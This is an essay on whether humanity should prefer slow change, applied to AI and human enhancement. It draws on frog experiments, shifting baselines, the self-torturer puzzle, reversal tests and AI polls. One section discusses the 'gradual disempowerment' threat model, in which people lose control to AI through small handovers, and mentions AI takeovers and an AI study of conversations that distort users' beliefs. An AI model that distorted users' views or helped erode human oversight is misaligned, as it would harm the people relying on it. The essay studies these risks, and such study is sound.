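If only the dying uploaded, a transition could last for centuries without loss of life, but everyone else would have centuries to get used to it. They might gradually accept a loss they would have refused if it had been proposed all at once. Critics of slow change usually illustrate this with the story of a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in cool water as it slowly heats, and dies.

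Émile Torres's essay in The Nation on merging with AI applies the story to students who let AI write their essays and lonely people who befriend chatbots. It quotes Sam Altman's remark that "the merge happens slowly". Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of anyone there who had used AI to write a whole assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. The show of hands is weaker evidence than it seems, because those students may have had the same few classmates in mind.

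### What the frogs did

In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs in water while looking for the location of the soul. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed in the water, but an intact one tried to escape when the temperature reached 25 °C. Three years later, a researcher named Heinzmann reported that even an intact frog would stay if the water warmed slowly enough. He had raised the temperature by less than 0.2 degrees a minute, compared with about 3.8 in Goltz's experiment.

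Modern biologists generally reject the story. The zoologist Victor Hutchison said that a frog in water warming by about one degree a minute becomes more and more active, and finally jumps out if it can. In 2020, Estefany Guevara-Molina and colleagues reported warming bullfrogs in a dry container, at rates from 0.17 to 0.87 degrees a minute. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the speed of heating made no difference. Eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died, but they were not the ones that warmed slowly. An experiment of 1875 had used slower heating than any of these, so the old reports may not be entirely wrong.

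### Weather, fish and coins

People seem to get used to slow changes. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, collected 2.18 billion posts that Americans made on Twitter between 2014 and 2016, and counted those about the weather. They compared each county's weekly temperatures with the average for the same week in 1981–1990. People posted more about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold for the place and season, or a hot week unusually hot. But when the same unusual temperatures recurred year after year, people stopped remarking on them after about five years. People seemed to judge the weather by what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

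To check whether people had found ways to cope with the unusual temperatures, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. They found that the temperatures still lowered mood after five to ten years. Frances Moore told Kerlin, in *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, that extreme temperatures "still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it".

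But people can stop talking about a change without accepting it. A woman who no longer posts about hot summers may still vote for a candidate who promises to address them. The study also covered only average temperatures, and people may not get used to floods and fires as easily.

People forget more when one generation replaces another. In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured decline from there. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome and supported it with anecdotes. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and reported catching up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on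 their best days. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had once been common. Old people may exaggerate their catches, so such tests also need independent records. But if people can forget what fish stocks were like within two or three generations, they could easily forget what it was like to think without an implant after ten.

Experiments can vary the size of the steps while keeping the total change the same. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2009) asked volunteers to approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. The estimates either rose gradually over many rounds or jumped to an inflated level. Across four experiments, volunteers objected less to dishonesty that grew gradually. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed misconduct in other studies. She denies the misconduct, but it would be unwise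 to rely on this result without independent support.

Small steps don't always make people more willing to go along, at least when the misconduct is their own. In a bribery game, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found that participants were more likely to commit serious corruption when they could do it at once than when they had to work up to it through smaller acts. This may be because one lapse is easier to excuse than several.

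How a change is presented also affects how people judge it. Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people the same warming as either continuous data, such as a town's winter temperatures, or yes-or-no data, such as whether its lake froze each year. In experiments with 799 participants, those who saw the yes-or-no data judged the impact of climate change to be greater by 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 66th percentile. They seem to have perceived a sudden shift that wasn't in the data. Such displays could alert people to a slow loss, but they could also make a harmless change look alarming.

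### The self-torturer

People can also go wrong when they know about every change. The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a man who wears a device that gives him a constant electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money always seems sensible. By setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

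His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. Quinn's solution is for him to try out the settings beforehand, choose a stopping point, and keep to it. Suppose he chooses 150, which brings him $1.5 million and a mild ache. When he gets there, one more step will look worthwhile, as it always does. But he knew that when he made his plan, so he has learned nothing that would justify abandoning it.

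Stopping at setting 150 may seem arbitrary when 151 would do equally well, but speed limits are useful despite being arbitrary in the same way. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) argue that the self-torturer doesn't need an exact number, because avoiding a life of pain is a vague aim, like writing a book. An author can take any particular day off and still finish the book, but can't take every day off.

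We can also doubt that each step is harmless. Suppose the man can't distinguish setting 19 from zero but can distinguish setting 20 from zero. Then the twentieth step made a difference, even though 19 and 20 feel the same when he compares them directly. He would have noticed the difference if he had kept comparing each setting with zero.

The puzzle is a problem for those who would accept a very gradual transformation if each generation endorsed the next. Even if every generation sincerely endorsed its successor, the first could still be right to reject the last. Quinn's solution is harder to apply across generations. The first generation might decide that implants may never do more than a tenth of anyone's thinking, but their great-grandchildren could object that they never agreed to this. A constitution that only a large majority can change might preserve the limit for a while, if people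 still see the point of it.

### Handing over one task at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI planning to take it. People deliberately steer institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people mainly because they need people to function, and that this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

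About 60 per cent of US output pays for labour, and about 70 per cent is consumer spending. Firms therefore need people as both workers and customers. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what firms produce.

Culture has depended on people too. Destructive ideas have often spread, but an idea that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas on their own, an ideology could thrive even if it was disastrous for humans.

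States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what even a dictator can do, but an automated army might not refuse.

Each handover can look reasonable to the people who make it. A lonely man finds an AI companion more patient than his friends. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses customers to a faster rival, and a country that keeps slow human commanders fears one that doesn't. Unlike the self-torturer, a firm or country may see the whole danger and still be unable to stop alone. Its competitors would carry on, so a stopping point would have to bind them too.

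The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby against limits. Even the remedies can backfire. If the state replaces lost wages with an income for everyone, people come to rely on a government that no longer needs them.

Not every kind of reliance on AI is a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost effective influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A town that lets AI run its buses can reverse that decision as long as someone has the authority to end the contract and someone can still plan a timetable.

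### Would people let it happen?

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control. It says AIs are unlikely to collude against people, since Chinese and American AIs would hardly work together, and expects a decentralised future with many checks and balances. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition between the AIs' owners pushes people out even without collusion, so rivalry between China and America could make things worse.

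*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more damaging objection. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and by default the owners are human. They could get truthful advice from AI systems that share their aims, and could see any loss of control coming. On this view, most people might become powerless while a small elite gained power. The post rates such an outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, as about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of all humans by technically aligned AI. That may be right, but a clerk who lost her job and her political influence would find little comfort in losing them to a few hundred owners instead of to machines. The post also argues, as Bentham's Bulldog does, that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good.

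Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. They include feedback that increases the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and revolt. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and expects AI to provoke similar conflicts.

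The Luddites noticed the danger very early but still lost, after the government sent soldiers and hanged some of them. Hollywood writers, whom the studios still needed, went on strike in 2023 and won rules on how studios may use AI. People are therefore likely to resist, but resistance works best while they still have work to withhold, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that work.

Research on AI use has so far focused on individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort someone's picture of reality, occurred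 in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated these cases more favorably than average. Yet some who sent messages Claude had written for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The rise may only reflect a change in who submitted ratings, and Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what happened after a conversation ended. The study also doesn't test whether economies or states are slipping out of human control. But it does show that people's approval at the time is poor evidence that they will be glad later.

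### Three kinds of acceptance

People may accept the result of a slow change because they didn't notice it, because they noticed but had lost the power to object, or because they learned something and changed their minds for good reasons. Many people found test-tube babies repugnant before the first was born in 1978, and seeing healthy children and happy parents was a good reason to think again.

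Outside observers would see people living quietly with the change in all three cases. The table suggests some ways to tell them apart.

| | They didn't notice | They couldn't object | They had good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show them an accurate record of how things were | Many are surprised and object | They knew already, and object in private | They knew already, and can explain why they prefer the present |
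| Offer them an affordable way back | Few take it until they see the record | Many take it | Few take it |
| Explain the whole change at once to informed outsiders | Most object | Most object | Many come to agree |

Secret ballots are especially useful for detecting when people comply because they have lost the power to refuse. In May 1989 East German officials reported that nearly 99 per cent of voters had supported the official candidates. They had falsified the count, but most people had also gone along with the vote. Ten months later, in a free election, the renamed ruling party won about 16 per cent.

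Good reasons are harder to identify, because people also change their minds for comfort. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that ideas in favour of replacing humanity may spread because they relieve painful tensions, whether or not they are true. An engineer who fears that his work is dangerous can feel like a hero again if he decides that AI deserves to inherit the world. A commenter replied that one could explain away concern about AI safety in a similar way. That seems right, so the comfort a belief brings doesn't show that it is false, but it is a reason to check whether the belief also persuades people who have nothing to gain from it.

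Even these tests work less well over many generations. The best judges of a change are people who have known both conditions, such as uploads who remember their bodies. The ten-year history from the opening would include billions of them, but in the ten-generation history nobody would remember life before the first implant. If the last children said they were glad to have no biological parts, they might be right, but they would know biological life only from records. If their successors could also make people feel affection for them, people might trust them too much to ask for the records.

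### Too slow to notice, too fast to stop

A sudden change is much harder to miss than a gradual one, but it may leave people no time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for this reason that AI takeovers and coups are more urgent problems than gradual disempowerment, which people can study and resist as it unfolds. This argument assumes that people will recognise gradual disempowerment while it is happening.

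A simple model shows how the two dangers compare. Suppose a transition removes 100 units of something people value, at a steady rate, and they raise the alarm once they see a loss of 10. They might compare the present with five years ago, roughly as Moore's Americans did with the weather, or with a record from before the transition began.

| Length of the transition | Alarm, if people compare with five years ago | Alarm, if they compare with the start | Time left if they notice |
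|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | after 5 weeks | after 5 weeks | 11 months |
| 5 years | after 6 months | after 6 months | 4.5 years |
| 10 years | after 1 year | after 1 year | 9 years |
| 50 years | after 5 years | after 5 years | 45 years |
| 100 years | never | after 10 years | 90 years |
| 300 years | never | after 30 years | 270 years |

If a response takes seven years, about as long as the EU needed for the main duties in its AI Act, people with short memories can stop only transitions that last between about 8 and 50 years. Shorter transitions end before these people can act, and longer ones go unnoticed. People who compare the present with how things were at the start do far better when the change is slow. The numbers are arbitrary, but a longer transition gives people more time to object only if they remember what they are losing.

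The model also assumes that people can still act when the alarm comes. An alarm after 30 years would be of little use if they had already given up the votes, jobs or skills they needed to respond. During a slow transition, people would therefore need to protect those, and to preserve knowledge of how people lived before it began. Archives would help, but a child with an implant would probably learn more from visiting a community that had never adopted implants.

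## Is the preference for slow change a bias?

People may sometimes get used to losses too easily, but they may also cling too stubbornly to what they have. Someone who wants humanity to change slowly could be responding to real dangers, or she could just prefer the familiar and look for reasons afterwards.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Preferring the status quo can be appropriate, as when someone keeps a good job. The preference is suspect when people would not have chosen the option if it hadn't already been in place.

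### Budgets, mugs and power cuts

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. One question asked how to divide a road-safety budget between cars and highways. When the questionnaire listed four possible splits without saying which was current, 18 per cent of students chose to give 70 per cent of the money to cars. When it described that split as the current one, 52 per cent chose it. Across all the questions, the results imply that an option chosen by half of people in a neutral choice between two would be chosen by about 59 per cent if it were presented as the status quo.

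Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found the bias again in choices about the safety budget, investments and jobs, but very little in the choice of colour for a new car. A buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer, whereas a person considering a job elsewhere may think of moving house and making new friends, even if the question doesn't mention them. Part of what looks like bias may therefore be a sensible guess about how much trouble a change would bring.

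In *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (1991), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler connect the bias with loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. In their best-known experiment, people who had just received a mug wanted about $7 to part with it, while people without one would pay only about $3. In a similar experiment, students received either a mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. Because the items were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap.

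Bostrom and Ord don't rely on the mug experiment, because people may grow fond of what they own, which isn't an error. They find a survey of Californian electricity customers harder to explain that way. One group had reliable power, and the other had cheaper, less reliable power. In the first group, 60 per cent preferred their existing combination of price and reliability, and 6 per cent preferred the other group's. In the second, 58 per cent preferred what they had, and 6 per cent preferred the more reliable service. Even this isn't conclusive, since households with frequent power cuts may already have bought generators and so have less need for a reliable supply.

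### The reversal tests

To separate bias from good judgement, Bostrom and Ord imagine a safe, affordable treatment that makes people more intelligent. Many people expect that it would do more harm than good. The reversal test is to ask them whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent instead. Most will say no, so they must believe that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because intelligence could have ended up at many levels and very few of them can be better than the levels around them. If people can't explain the coincidence, we have reason to suspect bias.

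The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test to its own view. It had many worries about longer lives, and asked whether these meant people should want to undo some of the last century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not want that and denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but it did not pursue the question. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse needs to argue for that claim.

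Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant for people who have an argument for the status quo. Suppose a poison in the water supply causes everyone mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Nearly everyone would want the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people slowly become more intelligent than they ever were. Hardly anyone would put poison back into the water to stop this. People who would leave the water alone are content with the result of enhancement, so it is hard to see why they should have refused it if there had never been any poison.

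In this story people recover from the poison gradually. If everyone woke up one morning with a far better memory, families and schools might have much more trouble coping. The test supports ending up with enhanced people, but it gives little guidance on how fast to get there. Bostrom and Ord also mostly set aside the possibility that a state's value depends on how it came about, which is what many of the moral questions about speed concern.

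### Two kinds of status quo

Suppose a woman thinks AI should not advance any faster than it does today. To apply the reversal test, we ask whether she would like it to advance more slowly. If she says yes, she passes, because she doesn't claim that today's pace is best. Bostrom and Ord treat the philosopher Michael Sandel the same way. He opposes the genetic enhancement of children, but he also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over them.

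The woman still has to say how slow the pace should be. If AI's abilities double every four months, would it be better if they doubled every eight months, or every sixteen? If she always prefers the slower pace, she actually wants no change. Otherwise, she has to choose a pace and explain why an even slower one wouldn't be better.

Answers to another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions suggest that people may choose such a stopping point somewhat arbitrarily. Students divided water between a town and its farmers during a drought. All had the same figures for each side's needs, but some read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, and others 300,000. The first group gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet, and the second 200,000. If people choose a pace of change this way, they may just ask for somewhat less than whatever they are used to.

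The double reversal test is more awkward for a man who thinks today's pace is about right. Suppose AI's abilities now double every four months, and an earthquake destroys so many chip factories that the doubling time rises to eight months. If he wouldn't want the old pace restored, he can't be very attached to it, and he should consider asking for a slower pace now. If he would, suppose the government restores it with a large research programme. Years later the factories reopen, and AI's abilities start to double every two months. He can consistently ask the government to close the programme, but then he must have a reason for preferring four months to two. If he would let the programme continue, he has a strong reason to support faster progress today.

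The status quo could be the present rate of change, as assumed so far, or the present state of the world. Nobody can preserve both, because a steady rate of change keeps changing the world. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, notes that what counts as the status quo can depend on the criterion. For example, a Coca-Cola drinker may care more about keeping the brand than about keeping the taste.

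The tests favour change when applied to the present state. Someone who opposes memory implants probably wouldn't want people to give up the notebooks and phones they already use to remember things, so she has to explain why today's amount of help is best. Now suppose a virus damages everyone's memory and implants restore it. When the virus dies out, people with implants remember better than anyone ever has. If she wouldn't ask them to remove the implants, she should wonder why she opposes implants for healthy people.

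She could therefore fail the test when it is applied to what humanity should be like, but pass when it is applied to how fast humanity should change. If she accepts that a world with implants would be better and only wants to reach it slowly, she passes in both cases. The tests are a serious challenge to people who want humanity to stay exactly as it is, but a much weaker one to people who want it to change slowly.

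Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is less reliable for very large changes. They accept that a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best point, so the test gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is big. Replacing humanity is about as big as a change can be. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose.

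Bostrom and Ord suggest a way to reach a large change through small ones. They imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are today, and ask at what point anyone should have objected. But the self-torturer could ask the same question about each setting of his device.

### Reasons that survive the test

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to defend the status quo against the simple reversal test. One is that evolution may already have found the best value for a trait, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. A defender of slow change might argue that it suits human minds because they evolved when tools stayed the same for thousands of years. But people also evolved a taste for sugar that now harms them, so what suited the Stone Age may not suit us. If the argument worked, it would also show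 that change has been much too fast for at least two centuries.

Person-affecting ethics is another possible defence, since it gives little reason to create better-off successors. Existing people might also lose something if they changed so much that they became different people. Bostrom and Ord answer that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. But children take nearly twenty years to grow up, so the comparison supports slow change.

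The remaining defences appeal to transition costs and risk. The metric system is better than American units, but the United States might reasonably decide that switching would cost too much. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes, cars and doorways. Bostrom and Ord think such costs are easy to exaggerate when the change is an increase in intelligence, because they arise only once while the benefits are permanent.

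That reply works against people who refuse to change at all. It doesn't work against those who accept the change and want to make it cheaper by taking longer, as the evidence on displaced workers suggests is sometimes possible. Suppose each year of a transition costs society 1 unit in postponed benefits, and the cost of adjusting is 400 units divided by the number of years it takes. For a transition of T years, the total cost is

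T + 400/T.

In a simple example, the harm from having to adjust to a transition is 400 units divided by its length in years, and the harm from delay is one unit per year. The total harm is lowest, at 40 units, for a 20-year transition. It is 85 units for both a five-year and an 80-year transition, and just over 500 for a 500-year one. If adjusting were 25 times as harmful, the best length would be 100 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why it can be reasonable to think that a transition could be either too fast or too slow. That view would be suspicious only if the best pace happened to be today's.

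Most arguments for slowness are about transition costs or risk. Workers need time to retrain, legislatures to pass laws, and mourners to mourn, and a pause after a small first step lets people see whether something has gone wrong. Nobody has to love the status quo to accept these arguments. (A preference for histories that improve steadily is different, but it isn't attachment to the present either.)

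Bias can still affect how much weight people give to the costs of fast change. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people expect their emotional reactions to last longer than they do. Someone who imagines losing her way of life may therefore overestimate how long she would grieve. Loss aversion could also make the jobs that AI destroys seem more important than the diseases it cures. Measuring the costs where possible is the best protection, because people who want to go faster also have reasons to underestimate them.

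### Keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. He thought people could value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of their own relation to it, and that they should accept some things as given. A museum that burned a Rembrandt to make room for a slightly better painting would be treating the Rembrandt as a mere container of value.

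Nebel uses Cohen's idea to argue that status quo bias can be fully rational. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children. It would be grotesque to tell Job that he had lost nothing. Nebel says an opponent of enhancement can answer the reversal test similarly, by pointing out that either raising or lowering intelligence would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present ways of life. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of enhancement could still outweigh the loss.

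Cohen's principle is a reply to Derek Shiller, who thinks humanity should make way for artificial minds that could live better. If humanity is valuable as the particular species it is, replacing it with happier successors isn't necessarily good. But the principle doesn't protect everything that exists. Nobody has a reason to cherish dementia, so the principle gives us no reason to delay a cure.

It also doesn't support the present *rate* of change. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without expense or trouble to anyone. Many people would see no reason to refuse just because the British have always driven on the left. A doubling time of four months is like the traffic rule in this respect, because it lacks the kind of value that gives us reason to preserve a Rembrandt.

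Cohen's principle most directly supports no change, at least where change would destroy something valuable, and slow change can destroy it too. The ten-generation history from the opening may even involve more losses than a fast change, because each generation creates a way of life worth keeping and the next one gives it up. Each generation would have a reason of Cohen's kind to stop where it was. So would the successors at the end, who would have no reason to bring humans back if that meant giving up their own way of life.

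Cohen's principle gives one good argument for slow change, because some valuable things can survive almost any alteration if it happens gradually. The University of Oxford has replaced all its members many times, and most of its rules, and it is still Oxford. If the government closed it tonight and opened a better university in the same buildings tomorrow, Oxford would be gone. If humanity is like a university in this respect, a slow transition could be a transformation of something that continues, while a quick one would be a replacement. But the argument works only if what people value about the thing also continues. If Oxford gradually became a chain of hotels over three centuries and kept its name, people who loved it as a place of learning would still have lost it.

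### What the polls ask

Polls regularly find that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or more carefully. The table draws on the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

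| Poll | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64, 27 and 8 per cent |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80 and 20 per cent |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Getting AI right even if that is slower, or rapid progress despite errors | 77 and 23 per cent |
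| AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72 and 8 per cent |

The wording of the polls matters a good deal. Two of them attach a reason to each answer, so they partly measure whether people care more about mistakes or about China, and few people would say they were against getting AI right. The AP-NORC question is more neutral, but people who answer "too fast" could mean that AI development should take a few months longer or that it should never have started.

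CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted it to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These views are compatible if both countries slow down, but otherwise they conflict.

Applied to the rate of change, the reversal test requires an explanation from the 27 per cent who think the pace is about right. The 64 per cent who think it is too fast don't claim that the present rate is best, though some of them may be biased towards the present state of the world. They may also be judging the pace against what they are used to. In 2023, when AI seems to have been improving more slowly than it is now, a large majority of voters already wanted it to slow down.

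Some evidence suggests that people hold values that would pass the test. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. These are concerns about risk and transition costs. But people can offer good reasons for a preference that really comes from habit, and it is hard to tell from a poll when they are doing so.

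If the wish to slow down came mainly from attachment to a world without AI, it should be strongest among older people. Poll results are mixed. Fox News found that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace, even though the younger group was three times as likely to use AI every month. But in the Axios Harris poll, 91 per cent of baby boomers preferred the slower approach, compared with 74 per cent of Generation Z.

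A pollster could test for bias more directly by copying the water question. Half the respondents would imagine that AI's abilities double every four months, the other half that they double every eight, and both groups would then choose the pace they thought best. If the second group chose a much slower pace than the first, the wish to slow down would depend heavily on the pace people were asked to imagine.
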